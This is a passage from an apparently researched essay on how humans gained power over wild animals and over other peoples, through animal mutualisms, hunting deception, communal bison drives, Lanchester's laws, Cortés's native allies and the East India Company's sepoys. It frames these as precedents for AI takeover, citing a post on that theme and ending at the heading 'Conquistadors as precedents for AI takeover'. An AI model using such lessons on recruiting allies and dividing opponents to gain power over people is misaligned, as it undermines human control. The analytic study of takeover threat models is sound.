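Over 44 days in 2018 and 2019, Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023), in *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, tracked mullet with underwater sonar, dolphins with drones and hydrophones, and fishers with GPS wristbands. The odds that a cast would catch any mullet were about 17 times higher when dolphins were present, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 304). The importance of timing is clearer. In 46% of 2,805 interactions, a dolphin gave a cue and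 the fishers cast promptly, after about eight seconds on average. These interactions produced 86% of the 4,955 mullet caught.

In *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026) counted the mullet in sonar images from 14 days of fishing to test whether dolphins and fishers simply turn up when fish are plentiful. Dolphins were no more numerous when there were more mullet, and coordination affected the catch 2.44 times as strongly as the abundance of fish did.

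The benefit to the dolphins is less certain, because nobody has measured how many fish they catch. After a well-timed cast, the dolphins stay underwater longer and make more of the rapid clicks they use when closing in on prey, and underwater footage shows them taking mullet from the nets. Over 12 years of surveys, Cantor and colleagues also found that dolphins that fished with people had about 13% higher survival than those that did not. The researchers attribute this mainly to location, since the cooperative dolphins spend more time near the fishing beach and less among the illegal nets that drown dolphins elsewhere in the lagoon.

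At Laguna, the dolphins mostly influence the fishers. When a dolphin dives, a row of fishers throw their nets. The dolphins do react to a good cast, but they start the exchange, and these studies do not show that a fisher can summon them or tell them where to drive the fish. The case is weaker evidence than the honeyguide case that humans gain power by signalling to animals, although it is just as good an example of cooperation.

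### Why these are partnerships and not domination

In both cases the animals are free to leave. Spottiswoode told WNYC's *How Wild Birds Team Up With Humans To Guide Them To Honey* (2016) that honeyguides are "in no way coerced". Wax supplements a diet of insects, so a bird can refuse to guide and still eat. Honey hunters have little power over honeyguides in Russell's sense of the word. A Hadza man finds 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it, but he cannot force the bird to guide him.

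These partnerships increase human power, but only over the bees and the mullet. The bird and the honey hunter defeat the bees together, which is closer to cooperation within a stronger group, here one that includes another species, than to influence over a weaker group.

The Hadza practice of burning honeycomb comes closest to domination, because the Hadza deliberately keep honeyguides hungry so that the birds will lead them to more honey. Brian Wood, who led that research, concludes in Hathaway (2014), *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey*, that cooperation can survive manipulation by one party. The manipulation still depends on the bird's appetite and willingness to come back. The Hadza's reason for burning the comb also does not show that the practice works. Showing that would require comparing hungry and well-fed birds.

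Partnerships like these are also rare. Only one of Africa's 17 honeyguide species is confirmed to cooperate with people, according to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* (2022). In Scientific American's *A Famed Dolphin-Human Fishing Partnership Is in Danger of Disappearing*, Mauricio Cantor says that most human interactions with wildlife today are antagonistic. Many partnerships between fishers and dolphins or whales have ended, and nearly all the remaining ones are in decline. These partnerships last only as long as both sides gain. In a model by Cantor and colleagues, a collapse in mullet numbers would end the Laguna partnership within 40 to 60 years, because fishers and dolphins would stop finding it worthwhile.

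### How much deception contributed to human power

Humans therefore rarely persuaded wild animals, except perhaps by imitating their calls, and there is no good case of humans bargaining with them. Domesticated animals are the main exception to human reliance on force and trickery, but they are not wild. Deception was common. Hunters on the plains of North America, in the Nevada desert and in Siberia all used it, and Brink considers disguise important to every type of bison hunting, including the solitary hunts that fed people for most of the year. Deception may be older and more widespread than archaeologists can show, because the hides and reeds used for disguises and decoys usually rot, although the Lovelock duck decoys survived in a dry cave.

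How much power people gained by deceiving animals depends on what they could have done without deception, not just on how often they used it, and this varied with their weapons. For a hunter with a spear or a short-range bow, getting close was most of the difficulty, and on some days a family must have eaten only because a hunter wore a wolf skin. But the same hunter could also wait downwind, set snares or join a communal hunt. None of the early accounts records what share of kills depended on deception, so any estimate for this period is a guess.

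It is clearer that deception contributed little to the later growth of human power, including the decline of wild mammals since the 1850s. Rifles reduced hunters' need to get close to animals, and farmers who ploughed up prairies removed the animals living there without having to deceive them.

A disguise could bring a bison within range, but it could not make the animal work, stay or submit. The hunter still needed a weapon to kill it, and he needed other people to kill a whole herd at once.

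## Cooperation among humans as a source of power over wild animals

To take a whole herd rather than one or two animals, people used communal drives, in which many people move the animals to a place where hunters can kill them, such as a corral, a lake or the foot of a cliff. Drives are the best-recorded way people gained power over wild animals by working together. But drives depend on more than cooperation among people, because a herd moves only if it responds to the people around it.

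### When a drive beat hunting alone

For *Why Do Humans Hunt Cooperatively?* (2024), Morin, Bird and colleagues collected 139 cases of communal drives with usable numbers, along with written descriptions, from anthropologists and early historical sources. They compared drives with encounter hunting, in which hunters search for game and pursue whatever they find. In some circumstances, drives brought in more food for the effort or failed less often. They also improved hunters' success with large hoofed animals that gather in groups, flee while a person is still far off, and run fast.

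Hunting in groups would help against fast herd animals. A lone hunter approaches from one side, so the herd can flee in any other direction. If several hunters spread out, an animal running from one may run toward another, which makes its speed much less useful.

Boyd and Richerson (2022) conclude in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* that before rifles, only communal hunting could supply the caribou hides Inuit households needed. By their account, a household needed about 30 hides a year for winter clothing and bedding, and had to get them all in early autumn, when the coats were thick and the holes left by fly larvae had healed. Lone hunters with bows had a low success rate, so people surrounded part of a herd and drove it into a lake or river, where others waiting in kayaks could easily spear the swimming animals.

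Hunters on the Great Plains depended less on cooperation. In *Imagining Head-Smashed-In*, Brink estimates that people organised large communal bison hunts perhaps once a year, sometimes less often, so the typical bison hunt was still solitary. A communal drive provided a large surplus of meat at once, which people could dry and mix with fat to make pemmican, a food that kept through the winter.

### How many people took part

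Boyd and Richerson argue that hunter-gatherers regularly cooperated in groups of hundreds, and communal hunts are a large part of their evidence. Many anthropologists have thought that hunter-gatherers cooperated mostly within bands of 20 or 30 people.

| Hunt | People | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Caribou drive near the Coppermine River, northern Canada, 1771 | 350 to 600 | An explorer's observation |
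| Pronghorn drives in western North America | 18 to more than 100 | Five ethnographic reports |
| Pronghorn corrals in northeastern Nevada | 143 on average | Length of the fences |
| Bison kill at Olsen-Chubbuck, Colorado, about 8,500 years ago | About 150 | Weight of the meat |
| Net hunts in the Congo Basin | Up to 60 or more | Counts of participants |

The observed numbers are more reliable than the estimates. The estimate for the Nevada corrals assumes that people built each one in a 12-hour day. Pronghorn hunts often lasted more than two weeks, and if people took ten days to build a corral, a tenth as many builders would have been enough. At Olsen-Chubbuck, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine and took about 57,000 pounds of meat. The estimate of 150 people there depends on how much meat each person is assumed to have been able to handle.

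Even the smaller gatherings took some organising. In the Great Basin, the dry region between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada, there was on average about one person per 31 square kilometres. A hundred people, counting children and the old, would have been spread over roughly 3,100 square kilometres, and some travelled as far as 90 kilometres to join a hunt. The blogger Michael Goff argues in *Cooperation in the Paleolithic* (2026) that if no more than a third of a community could take part in a hunt, then a hunt with a hundred participants drew on about 300 people, more than a single band.

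Goff nonetheless thinks that Boyd and Richerson overstate their case, because a list of large hunts doesn't show how common such hunts were. Boyd and Richerson admit that their examples are not a random sample. They looked where they expected to find large-scale cooperation and left out sources that gave no evidence of it. It is also uncertain how long people have hunted some prey communally. *The Communal Pronghorn Hunt*, a review covering western North America, finds compelling evidence of the practice in recent centuries but much sparser and more ambiguous evidence for the remote past.

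Goff's criticism matters most for Boyd and Richerson's main question, how human psychology evolved, because large hunts may have had little effect on evolution if they were rare. It matters less for explaining human power over animals. A method used once a year, or once in ten years, could still give people control over animals they could not otherwise catch in such numbers.

### Traps that needed no influence

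Some methods of cooperative hunting and fishing would have worked on inanimate objects too. Every spring the Yurok of northern California built a weir, a fence of wooden posts and panels, across the Klamath River to stop salmon from swimming upstream, and it would have stopped driftwood just as well. According to Boyd and Richerson, several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 put up the weir. After ten days the Yurok took it down so that the remaining fish could pass.

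The weir also shows that a group can do what its members could not do separately. A man alone might eventually have cut all the timber, but the spring river would have washed away his half-built weir before he could finish it, and the salmon would have passed by then.

Time mattered less for the stone fish traps on the island of Mer, in the Torres Strait north of Australia. The sea covered the trap walls at high tide and exposed them at low tide, leaving fish stranded behind them. An average wall was about 300 metres long and contained about 150,000 kilograms of stone. Carrying it to the shore at 35 kilograms a load would have taken about 4,300 trips. One person making ten trips a day could have moved it all in 14 months. But fish could swim out through any gap, so that person would have caught little until the wall was nearly complete. A group could have finished in weeks, and each member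 would have given up only a small part of the year.

Pronghorn corrals come between weirs and bison drives, because a fence physically held the animals but people still had to frighten them toward it. Pronghorn can sprint at 100 kilometres an hour but are very poor at jumping over high obstacles. At Whisky Flat, near Mono Lake in California, hunters used about 5,000 juniper posts to build a corral and a 2.3-kilometre fence leading into it.

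### The buffalo jump

The buffalo jump at Head-Smashed-In, in southern Alberta, combined influence and cooperation more thoroughly. Hunters used it from about 5,700 to about 700 years ago to stampede bison over a cliff. Nobody recorded the hunts there in writing, so descriptions of them combine the site's archaeology with travellers' and Indigenous people's records of similar hunts elsewhere on the plains.

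The preparations began with the drive lanes, two lines of small stone piles that formed a funnel leading to the cliff. Single lines ran for several kilometres across the grassland. A bison could have walked between or over the low piles. People made them look more formidable by adding brush and strips of hide that flapped in the wind.

The herd usually grazed beyond the mouth of the funnel, and buffalo runners, young men trained by older runners, brought it in. Some wore bison calf skins, went to the side of the herd nearest the lanes, and bleated like lost calves. When cows walked over to investigate, the runners moved slowly into the funnel. A Blackfoot account, Glenbow Museum's *Buffalo Hunters and the Pisskan*, adds that other runners pushed the herd by wearing wolf robes, because bison that spotted a wolf became nervous and moved away. ("Pisskan" is the Blackfoot word for a buffalo jump.)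 Herds usually tolerated wolves, so the bison may have edged away rather than fled.

Luring a herd could take hours or days. Thomas Woolsey, a traveller in the mid-1800s, reported that one man might lure a herd for up to two days. The wind had to blow from the herd toward the people waiting at the cliff. In 1809 the fur trader Alexander Henry watched a Blackfoot hunt in which the wind was wrong, and every herd that came near the lanes turned away.

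Once the herd was inside the funnel, many more people joined in. Brink pictures dozens and probably hundreds of them along the lanes, including women and older children in many tribes. They stayed out of sight until the bison came too close to one side, then stood up, shouted and waved robes until the animals turned back toward the middle. As the herd passed, people closed in behind it so that it could not go back. Weasel Tail, a Blackfoot man, described how a lookout on a hill signalled to the women and children hiding behind piles of willow.

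People driving bison toward a cliff kept the herd calm for most of the way, letting it rest and even graze between short advances. Bison are agile enough to turn or stop at the edge, and go over only if the animals behind push them. In a long stampede, the strong would have pulled ahead of the old, the young and the sick, leaving a thin line with room to turn. So the people waited until the herd was a few hundred metres from the edge and still tightly packed. Then a crowd closed in from behind and panicked it.

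The terrain helped the hunters because the last stretch sloped downhill, which makes it harder for a front-heavy animal like a bison to stop, and because the cliff edge, seen from upslope, blended into the prairie beyond. The route also curved near the end, as at several other kill sites, so the bison were not looking straight at the drop.

Hunters at the bottom killed the survivors with arrows and spears. Then they had to process the carcasses before the meat spoiled. Boyd and Richerson describe people dragging hundreds of animals, each weighing about 500 kilograms, away from the cliff, skinning them quickly so they would cool, and cutting the meat into thin strips to dry. They smashed the bones and boiled them for grease in hide-lined pits, heating the water with thousands of stones carried from a riverbed six kilometres away. Brink suggests that they divided the tasks as on an assembly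 line.

### Removing the decoys, then the people

Without disguises, the hunters would have lost their most delicate method for the stage Brink considers the hardest, getting a free-roaming herd to one chosen place, and more drives would have failed. But they had other ways of moving a herd. The anthropologist David Mandelbaum recorded that young Plains Cree men surrounded a herd at night and drove it steadily toward a corral by slapping folded robes on the ground. Kane and Henry described hunters using smoke from a small fire to get a herd moving. Billy Strikes With A Gun, a Piikani elder whom Brink interviewed in the 1980s, explained that hunters in winter sometimes laid a false trail of frozen dung to the cliff, because bison trust a path other bison have used. The caribou drives also worked without a runner dressed as a calf, provided enough people took part.

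Without helpers, equally skilled runners could still have led the herd into the lanes, and perhaps some way along them. But with nobody at the sides or rear, the bison could have left the funnel as soon as something alarmed them. If they had stayed calm and followed a runner to the cliff, they would have stopped at the top. Even if they had gone over, a few men could have butchered only a small fraction of them before the meat rotted.

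So the drive depended more on the number of people than on the disguises, but it also depended on influencing the bison. Almost everything that people did along the lanes was intimidation. Neither the stones nor a waved robe could physically stop an animal that weighs ten times as much as a person, and a few herds charged through the lines and trampled the people there. If bison had been indifferent to people, the hunt would have been impossible.

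Working as a group gave hunters control over where the bison ran. Brink puts the chance of success close to zero for hunters who simply ran at the herd waving and shouting, as visitors to Head-Smashed-In often imagine they did, because nobody can predict where a frightened herd will go. One person with a robe can make bison run, but driving them to a particular cliff takes a hundred people standing in the right places and moving at the right times. Each person's signal to the animals was as crude as a scarecrow's, and the complicated communication took place among the people.

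Big drives let people with only spears, and later bows, take a winter's food from animals that could outrun them. The number of animals killed per hunter understates this benefit. Kane and François killed one bison each by imitating a wolf attack, while the hunters at Olsen-Chubbuck killed about 200, or 1.3 for each of the estimated 150 people. This comparison understates the drive's advantage, since Kane's party had guns and he was describing a success, but it suggests that big drives could be worthwhile without multiplying each person's catch.

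### What numbers buy in a fight

Some animals stand and fight, and so do other people. A simple mathematical model describes how much a side in a fight gains from acting together. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked it out during the First World War, and *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) applies it to human evolution.

Let one side start with A₀ fighters and the other with B₀, and let A and B be the numbers still fighting at a given moment. A fighter's quality is the rate at which he or she can put opponents out of action, which is a for each fighter on the first side and b for each on the second.

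In the first kind of fight, people can meet only one against one, as in a narrow pass. The number actually fighting, L, is then the same on both sides, and everyone else waits behind them. The losses are:

dA/dt = −bL and dB/dt = −aL

Dividing one equation by the other removes L, so the two sides lose fighters in a constant ratio, b to a. The first side wins if aA₀ is greater than bB₀. This is Lanchester's linear law, under which a side's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers.

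In the second kind of fight, everyone can attack at once, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents it faces:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing again and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB. Adding up the losses over the whole fight gives:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

The first side now wins if aA₀² is greater than bB₀². Under this square law, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

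The laws give very different results when ten fighters of quality 1 face five of quality 4. If they fight one at a time, the linear law gives the ten a strength of 10 and the five a strength of 20, so the five win and about half of them survive. If all of them can fight at once, the strengths are 1 × 10² and 4 × 5², both 100, so the sides are evenly matched. With one more fighter, the larger side would win with four or five of its eleven members left. Doubling a side's numbers is therefore worth as much as making each of its fighters four times as good when all can fight at once.

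Outnumbering an opponent also lowers each fighter's risk of dying. Johnson and MacKay calculate this risk for a side that outnumbers an equally skilled opponent three to one and fights until the opponent is destroyed. Each member of the larger side has a one in three chance of dying under the linear law, but only about a one in 18 chance under the square law. The lower risk makes it easier to find people willing to fight.

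The larger side gets this advantage only if its members can attack together. In 1867 the Sioux leader Crazy Horse led about a thousand warriors against 26 American soldiers and a few armed civilians. The soldiers were behind a ring of wagons, and the warriors who approached on foot came up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the shots of those behind. The Sioux withdrew after several hours, in large part because of the soldiers' new rifles, but also because only a few warriors could fight at a time.

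The evidence that real fights follow the square law is mixed. Johnson and MacKay find little support for it in the results of modern battles, which are usually closer to the linear law because an outnumbered army can often find ground where its opponents can't all attack. They think the square law fits surprise raids better, in which several people attack one or two victims. Experiments with wild chimpanzees provide some support. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002) used recorded calls and found that a model based on the square law predicted when chimpanzees would be willing to enter a fight. In that model, they should join a fight between groups only if they outnumber the other side by at least 1.5 to one.

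Larger groups also find it harder to act together. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews contests between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins, but vervet monkeys were an exception. Their larger groups were more spread out, and more spread-out groups were less likely to win.

Lanchester's laws describe fights, in which each side tries to reduce the other's numbers. They don't cover hunting prey that flees, such as a running bison, where the hunters' problem is to stop the animal from escaping. Surrounding a herd in a circle with a radius of 100 metres, with someone every ten metres, takes about 63 people. Thirty people at that spacing would leave about half the circle open and might catch nothing. Adding people to a drive may therefore bring little benefit until there are enough to close the gaps, whereas each additional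 person in a fight helps somewhat.

### Why other animals rarely cooperate on this scale

Working together is useful, but few other animals do it in large groups. Boyd and Richerson explain that it is difficult because everyone in a group benefits from a successful battle or hunt, including those who did not help. Economists call this the free-rider problem. In a battle of 300 people, one person who hangs back reduces his own risk and hardly affects the result. Anyone who punishes him bears the whole burden of doing so, while everyone benefits.

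Animals in small groups can sustain some cooperation by helping relatives, or by helping only those who help them in return. Neither method works well among hundreds of strangers. Most mammals and birds do not have hundreds of close relatives, and if each member of a large group stops cooperating whenever another member fails to, a single mistake can end the cooperation.

Plains hunters faced this problem more urgently, since one person could ruin a drive by acting too soon. Brink describes how the Omaha handled it in their communal bison hunts, which were not always drives. They put the whole tribe under the authority of one respected man, who fasted and prayed before the hunt and decided where people camped and when they moved. They kept strictly silent near the herd and muzzled or killed dogs that barked. Anyone who started before the signal faced a severe reprimand. The Congo Basin net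 hunters relied on a simpler incentive, letting each net's owner keep the animals it caught.

Chimpanzees are the obvious comparison because they hunt monkeys in groups. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes the hunters as separate agents, each pursuing its own goal. In this account, one chimpanzee starts chasing a monkey and others see an opportunity, but they don't communicate to begin or organise the hunt. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that some populations usually hunt cooperatively, although chimpanzees can also catch prey alone. The two accounts disagree partly about how much coordination a group hunt needs to count as cooperation. On either account, chimpanzee hunts involve nothing like the building of a two-kilometre fence.

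A 2007 experiment suggests that the difference begins early in life. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the right tool, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. The researchers concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from others, and that these skills appear before most other differences in intelligence.

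Other researchers doubted that the comparison was fair. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children had dealt with members of their own species, often with a parent nearby, whereas the apes had to learn from and communicate with humans. David Leavens and colleagues later argued that the two groups also had very different upbringings, since children grow up among people who regularly point at things and captive apes often don't. These objections apply mainly to the social tasks, where the large gap appeared, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

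Even if the gap is real, it doesn't distinguish influence from cooperation, since understanding others helps with both. But the tests most directly measured learning from another human, which is how knowledge spreads within a group. None of the tasks required a child to change a wild animal's behaviour or to coordinate with a hundred other children.

### Ants, wolves and Neanderthals

Cooperation alone is not sufficient for dominance, since ants and wolves both cooperate and neither has come to dominate other animals as humans have. In *Sapiens* (2014), a popular history of humankind, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that humans rule the world because they alone can cooperate flexibly with countless strangers. He thinks they manage this by believing in the same stories about gods, nations and money. In his account, ants and bees cooperate in huge numbers, but rigidly and with close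 relatives. Wolves and chimpanzees cooperate more flexibly, but only with small numbers of individuals they know well.

The record of communal hunting supports Harari's point about flexibility. The same people could gather for a pronghorn drive, divide into families, and meet again elsewhere for another purpose. They could also change the plan when the wind changed or the herd turned. An ant colony, by contrast, can't decide to build a better kind of nest. The Omaha also gave the leader of a hunt religious authority, which is the sort of shared belief that Harari has in mind.

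Other kinds of human are harder cases for Harari. Boyd and Richerson describe evidence of at least two mass kills of bison at Gran Dolina, a cave in Spain, about 400,000 years ago. The hunters probably belonged to an earlier human species, *Homo heidelbergensis*. At Salzgitter-Lebenstedt in Germany, Neanderthals killed many reindeer about 54,000 years ago, probably in a single hunt. The site is in a narrow valley that opens onto a wide plain, and the archaeologists who studied it suggest every member of the society had to help drive the animals in. If these interpretations are right, people cooperated flexibly in large hunts hundreds of thousands of years before humans dominated the earth, and one of the species that did so died out.

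Harari could reply that a Neanderthal community was still a group of people who knew one another. That may be true, but the explanation would then lie outside hunting, since a hundred people are enough for a buffalo jump and most of them could have known one another too. Later humans cooperated in much larger numbers with people they never met, including across generations through shared knowledge, and Neanderthals apparently did so less. The people who drove bison at Head-Smashed-In used lanes that their ancestors had laid out and tricks that older runners had taught them. Such knowledge can keep growing long after a hunt has enough people.

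### The rifle objection

Communal drives had largely disappeared by the late nineteenth century. Morin and colleagues attribute this to the effects of colonisation on Indigenous societies and to the spread of repeating rifles and dogs, which made encounter hunting more attractive. Boyd and Richerson similarly note that twentieth-century anthropologists seldom saw communal caribou hunts, probably because firearms had made small hunts much more effective.

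This is a serious problem for the view that humans dominated animals by cooperating. If one person with a rifle could do the work of fifty people with robes, cooperation was only one way of catching animals, and people gave it up when they found an easier one. Human power also did not decline along with the drives, as the fall in wild mammals since the 1850s shows.

Colonisation explains part of the disappearance. A community that has lost its land or many of its members may be unable to organise a drive, even if drives still work better than hunting alone. But this does not explain why rifles made such a difference where communities survived. The objection is right that cooperation in the hunt itself was replaceable.

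Making a repeating rifle, however, takes cooperation among miners, metalworkers, chemists and traders, who may never meet one another or the hunter. None of this work requires deceiving or frightening wild animals.

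## When power over others requires winning them over

A hunter with a rifle does not have to win over the animal, but most conquerors of other people had to recruit, pay or persuade part of the population they meant to rule. Language explains only part of this difference. Conquerors also wanted different things from people than hunters want from animals, and they had more to fear.

### What makes influence worth using

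Influence on the weaker party is most useful when three conditions hold:

1. Need: the stronger party wants something that only the weaker party can give, such as labour, knowledge or consent.
2. Communication: one side can make a request, an offer or a threat that the other understands.
3. Resistance: the weaker party could otherwise organise against the stronger one.

A stronger party may try to influence a weaker one because it needs something from them or because they could resist, and either reason may be enough. A factory owner whose workers could never strike would still have to get them to work. An army crossing a valley may want nothing from the villagers except that they leave it alone. Without communication, the stronger party can still frighten or deceive the weaker one, but it cannot persuade them or bargain with them.

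The word "only" matters in the condition about need. If the stronger party can get the same labour elsewhere for less, the weaker party has nothing to bargain with, however good its work is.

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined humans living among rational creatures so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not, because people could take whatever they wanted without suffering for it. The relationship would be "absolute command on the one side, and servile obedience on the other". Hume thought humans plainly had this relationship with animals.

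The description fits domesticated animals such as oxen better than wild animals such as bison. Obeying a command requires understanding it, and wild animals mostly flee, hide or fight instead of obeying people.

### Why hunters and farmers could do without it

Hunters wanted meat, hides and bone, which they could get by killing animals. Farmers wanted land, and since bison held no legal title to the prairie, farmers could take it without the animals' agreement.

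The communal drive is a partial exception, because hunters could not have carried hundreds of bison to the cliff and needed the animals to move there themselves. This need helps explain why influence mattered more in drives than in most other hunting, but the need lasted a few days at most. Honeyguides meet the conditions of need and communication better than any game animal.

Bison could charge the people along the lanes, but a herd that escaped could not warn distant herds about the cliff or organize a joint attack on the camp. A speaker in a short Big Think piece makes the same point about gorillas, which could save their species only by conspiring against humans, but cannot. The speaker adds that humans never conspired against gorillas either, but did not care enough about them.

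Domesticated animals are different because people wanted them alive, docile and able to work, for example by pulling ploughs. People therefore fed, trained and calmed these animals, and bred from those that were easiest to manage.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

All three conditions held when the Spaniard Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519. By HistoryNet's count he began with 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, against an empire of many millions. He needed warriors, porters, food and people who knew the country.

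At first, Cortés needed two interpreters. Joshua Rapp Learn, in *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, describes how the Maya gave him several slaves, including Malintzin, a woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Gerónimo de Aguilar, a friar who had lived among the Maya for years after a shipwreck, translated between Maya and Spanish. Through them, Cortés could talk to the Totonacs, a coastal people who resented the Aztec tax collectors. The Totonacs told him about the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs.

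The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about 20 days, showing that they could resist, then agreed to a truce and added between 10,000 and 20,000 warriors to Cortés's 500 or so. Two years later, Cortés besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in present-day Mexico City. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts Cortés's army at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than 1%.

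These allies were free to leave, since a thousand Spaniards could hardly have made them stay or come back. In a battle at the end of June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 others, about a tenth of the company, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allies then went home. They returned in July, once hunger, disease and fighting had forced the defenders back into one district of the city and the siege looked likely to succeed.

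Some allies gave Cortés help that more soldiers could not have replaced. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and the Spaniards attacked it with boats that carried the cannon, masts and rigging from the ships Cortés had scuttled on the coast. They launched the boats from Texcoco, an Aztec city that had changed sides. The archaeologist David Carballo told Learn that the Spaniards could not have used these weapons against the capital without Texcoco's cooperation.

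It is less clear who was influencing whom. The Tlaxcalans were the weaker party only in the sense that Spain eventually ruled them. In 1519 they outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. Cortés first had to win them over, but Carballo thinks they probably also saw the Spaniards as one more force they could use for their own ends. The two groups then cooperated against the Aztecs, and together they were the stronger side.

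### The East India Company's Indian soldiers

The British East India Company came to govern two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent with armies made up mostly of Indians. It had several reasons to hire them. Herring, in the journal *Essays in History*, explains that Indian soldiers were cheaper and easier to recruit than Europeans, and that they were used to the climate and less likely to fall ill. The soldiers had reasons of their own. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*, many joined for better pay than they could get elsewhere and for a chance to raise their standing in society. ("Sepoy" was the usual word for an Indian infantryman in the Company's service.)

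The balance of numbers was less extreme than in Mexico, but local people still made up most of each force:

| Force | From the invading country | Local allies or recruits | Locals per invader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés and the Tlaxcalans, 1519 | About 500 | 10,000 to 20,000 | 20 to 40 |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 | 80 to 200 |
| The Company's Bengal Army, 1857 | 24,000 | 135,000 | Almost 6 |
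| All the Company's forces, 1857 | About 45,000 | More than 230,000 | About 5 |

The National Army Museum's *Why did the Indian Mutiny happen?*, the source of the Bengal Army figures, also describes what happened when the Company lost these men's loyalty. The soldiers already resented their pay, their poor prospects of promotion and their officers' contempt for Indian culture. In 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with pig and cow fat, which would have offended both Muslims and Hindus. Mutinies eventually affected all ten of the Bengal Army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 Indian infantry regiments. The museum counts only 35,000 British soldiers in the whole subcontinent then, fewer than the encyclopedia does, and reinforcements took months to arrive.

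The Company survived largely because other Indians did not join the rebellion. Few soldiers in its Madras and Bombay armies mutinied, and Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas supported the British, partly because they feared a return to rule by the Mughals, the dynasty that had dominated India before the Company. The rebels also disagreed about what should replace the Company. Most of the mutinous soldiers hoped to restore the Mughal emperor, but the people of Oudh wanted their own deposed ruler back, and the people of Jhansi wanted their old state back.

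Hume argued that a ruler needs the loyalty of his army more than that of his other subjects. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he wrote that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", against their wishes, but had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". A ruler who has won over enough soldiers can therefore use force on everyone else. The Company recruited its soldiers from the conquered population, so by winning over a minority of Indians it gained much of the force it used on the rest.

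### Robinson's theory of collaboration

The British historian Ronald Robinson built a general theory from cases like these. As Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain in *Cooperation and Empire*, earlier theories had looked for the causes of imperialism mainly in Europe. Robinson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that local collaborators helped to create empires, sustain them and eventually end them. He asked how a handful of European officials had managed to manipulate the varied societies of Africa and Asia, and how comparatively small nationalist elites had then persuaded the officials to leave.

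Conquerors needed the cooperation of conquered people partly because they could not staff an empire themselves. The historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, whom Bührer and colleagues quote, write that rulers could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors, and so depended on "the skills, knowledge and authority of people from a conquered society". According to Bührer and colleagues, colonial states lost touch with their subjects when they replaced chiefs and other traditional intermediaries with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century, and this was one of the main causes of decolonisation.

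Bührer and colleagues accept most of this but think that Robinson focused too much on elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. At the court of Hyderabad, in southern India, the first British envoys had to follow local forms of diplomacy. The ruler treated them as possible clients and cooperated on condition that they supplied troops against his Indian enemies. In Bengal, Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served earlier Indian governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s even though he saw that the Company's misrule was draining the province's wealth.

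A more serious limit of Robinson's theory is that cooperation with an empire was often not voluntary. When colonial states failed to get cooperation, they usually tried to enforce it violently, and officials often used coercion to obtain the declarations of consent they sent home. *Collaborators and Empire* similarly finds practices now called collaboration in every empire in history, including among slaves, with motives ranging from willing to coerced. The number of local people in an empire's service therefore shows how much the empire needed them, but it is a poor measure of how persuasive the empire was, because many of them obeyed out of fear, and frightening people takes much less skill than winning them over as allies.

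### When invaders wanted only the land

If invaders win people over partly because they need them, we would expect less of it when the invaders want a people's land and not their labour. Patrick Wolfe (2013), in *The Settler Complex*, describes this pattern in colonies where Europeans came to stay. Settlers generally began by trying to persuade the local people to work for them, but in most industries they soon gave up. Enslaved locals could escape to communities nearby, and many died of diseases the settlers had brought. Wolfe also observes that relying on a population while trying to get rid of it was a poor policy.

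So settlers brought in other workers, including slaves, convicts and indentured labourers. This had little to do with the skills of the local people. In Fiji, Europeans dismissed Fijians as useless workers and imported South Asians to replace them, yet Fijians proved well suited to the sugar plantations of Queensland, where planters used them to avoid depending on Aboriginal people. In the United States, settlers drove some 70,000 Choctaws, Cherokees and other Native Americans off their land in the South and brought in hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people to grow cotton on it. Slaveholders kept enslaved people alive because their labour was valuable, whereas Native Americans, in Wolfe's words, "got in the way of settler expansion".

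This is the closest human parallel to the treatment of wild animals, and it supports the condition about need, because both peoples could speak and resist. Exceptions include the Spanish mines in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry, where invaders did want local labour. Where invaders did not want it, they still had a reason to negotiate with any nation strong enough to fight.

### Conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

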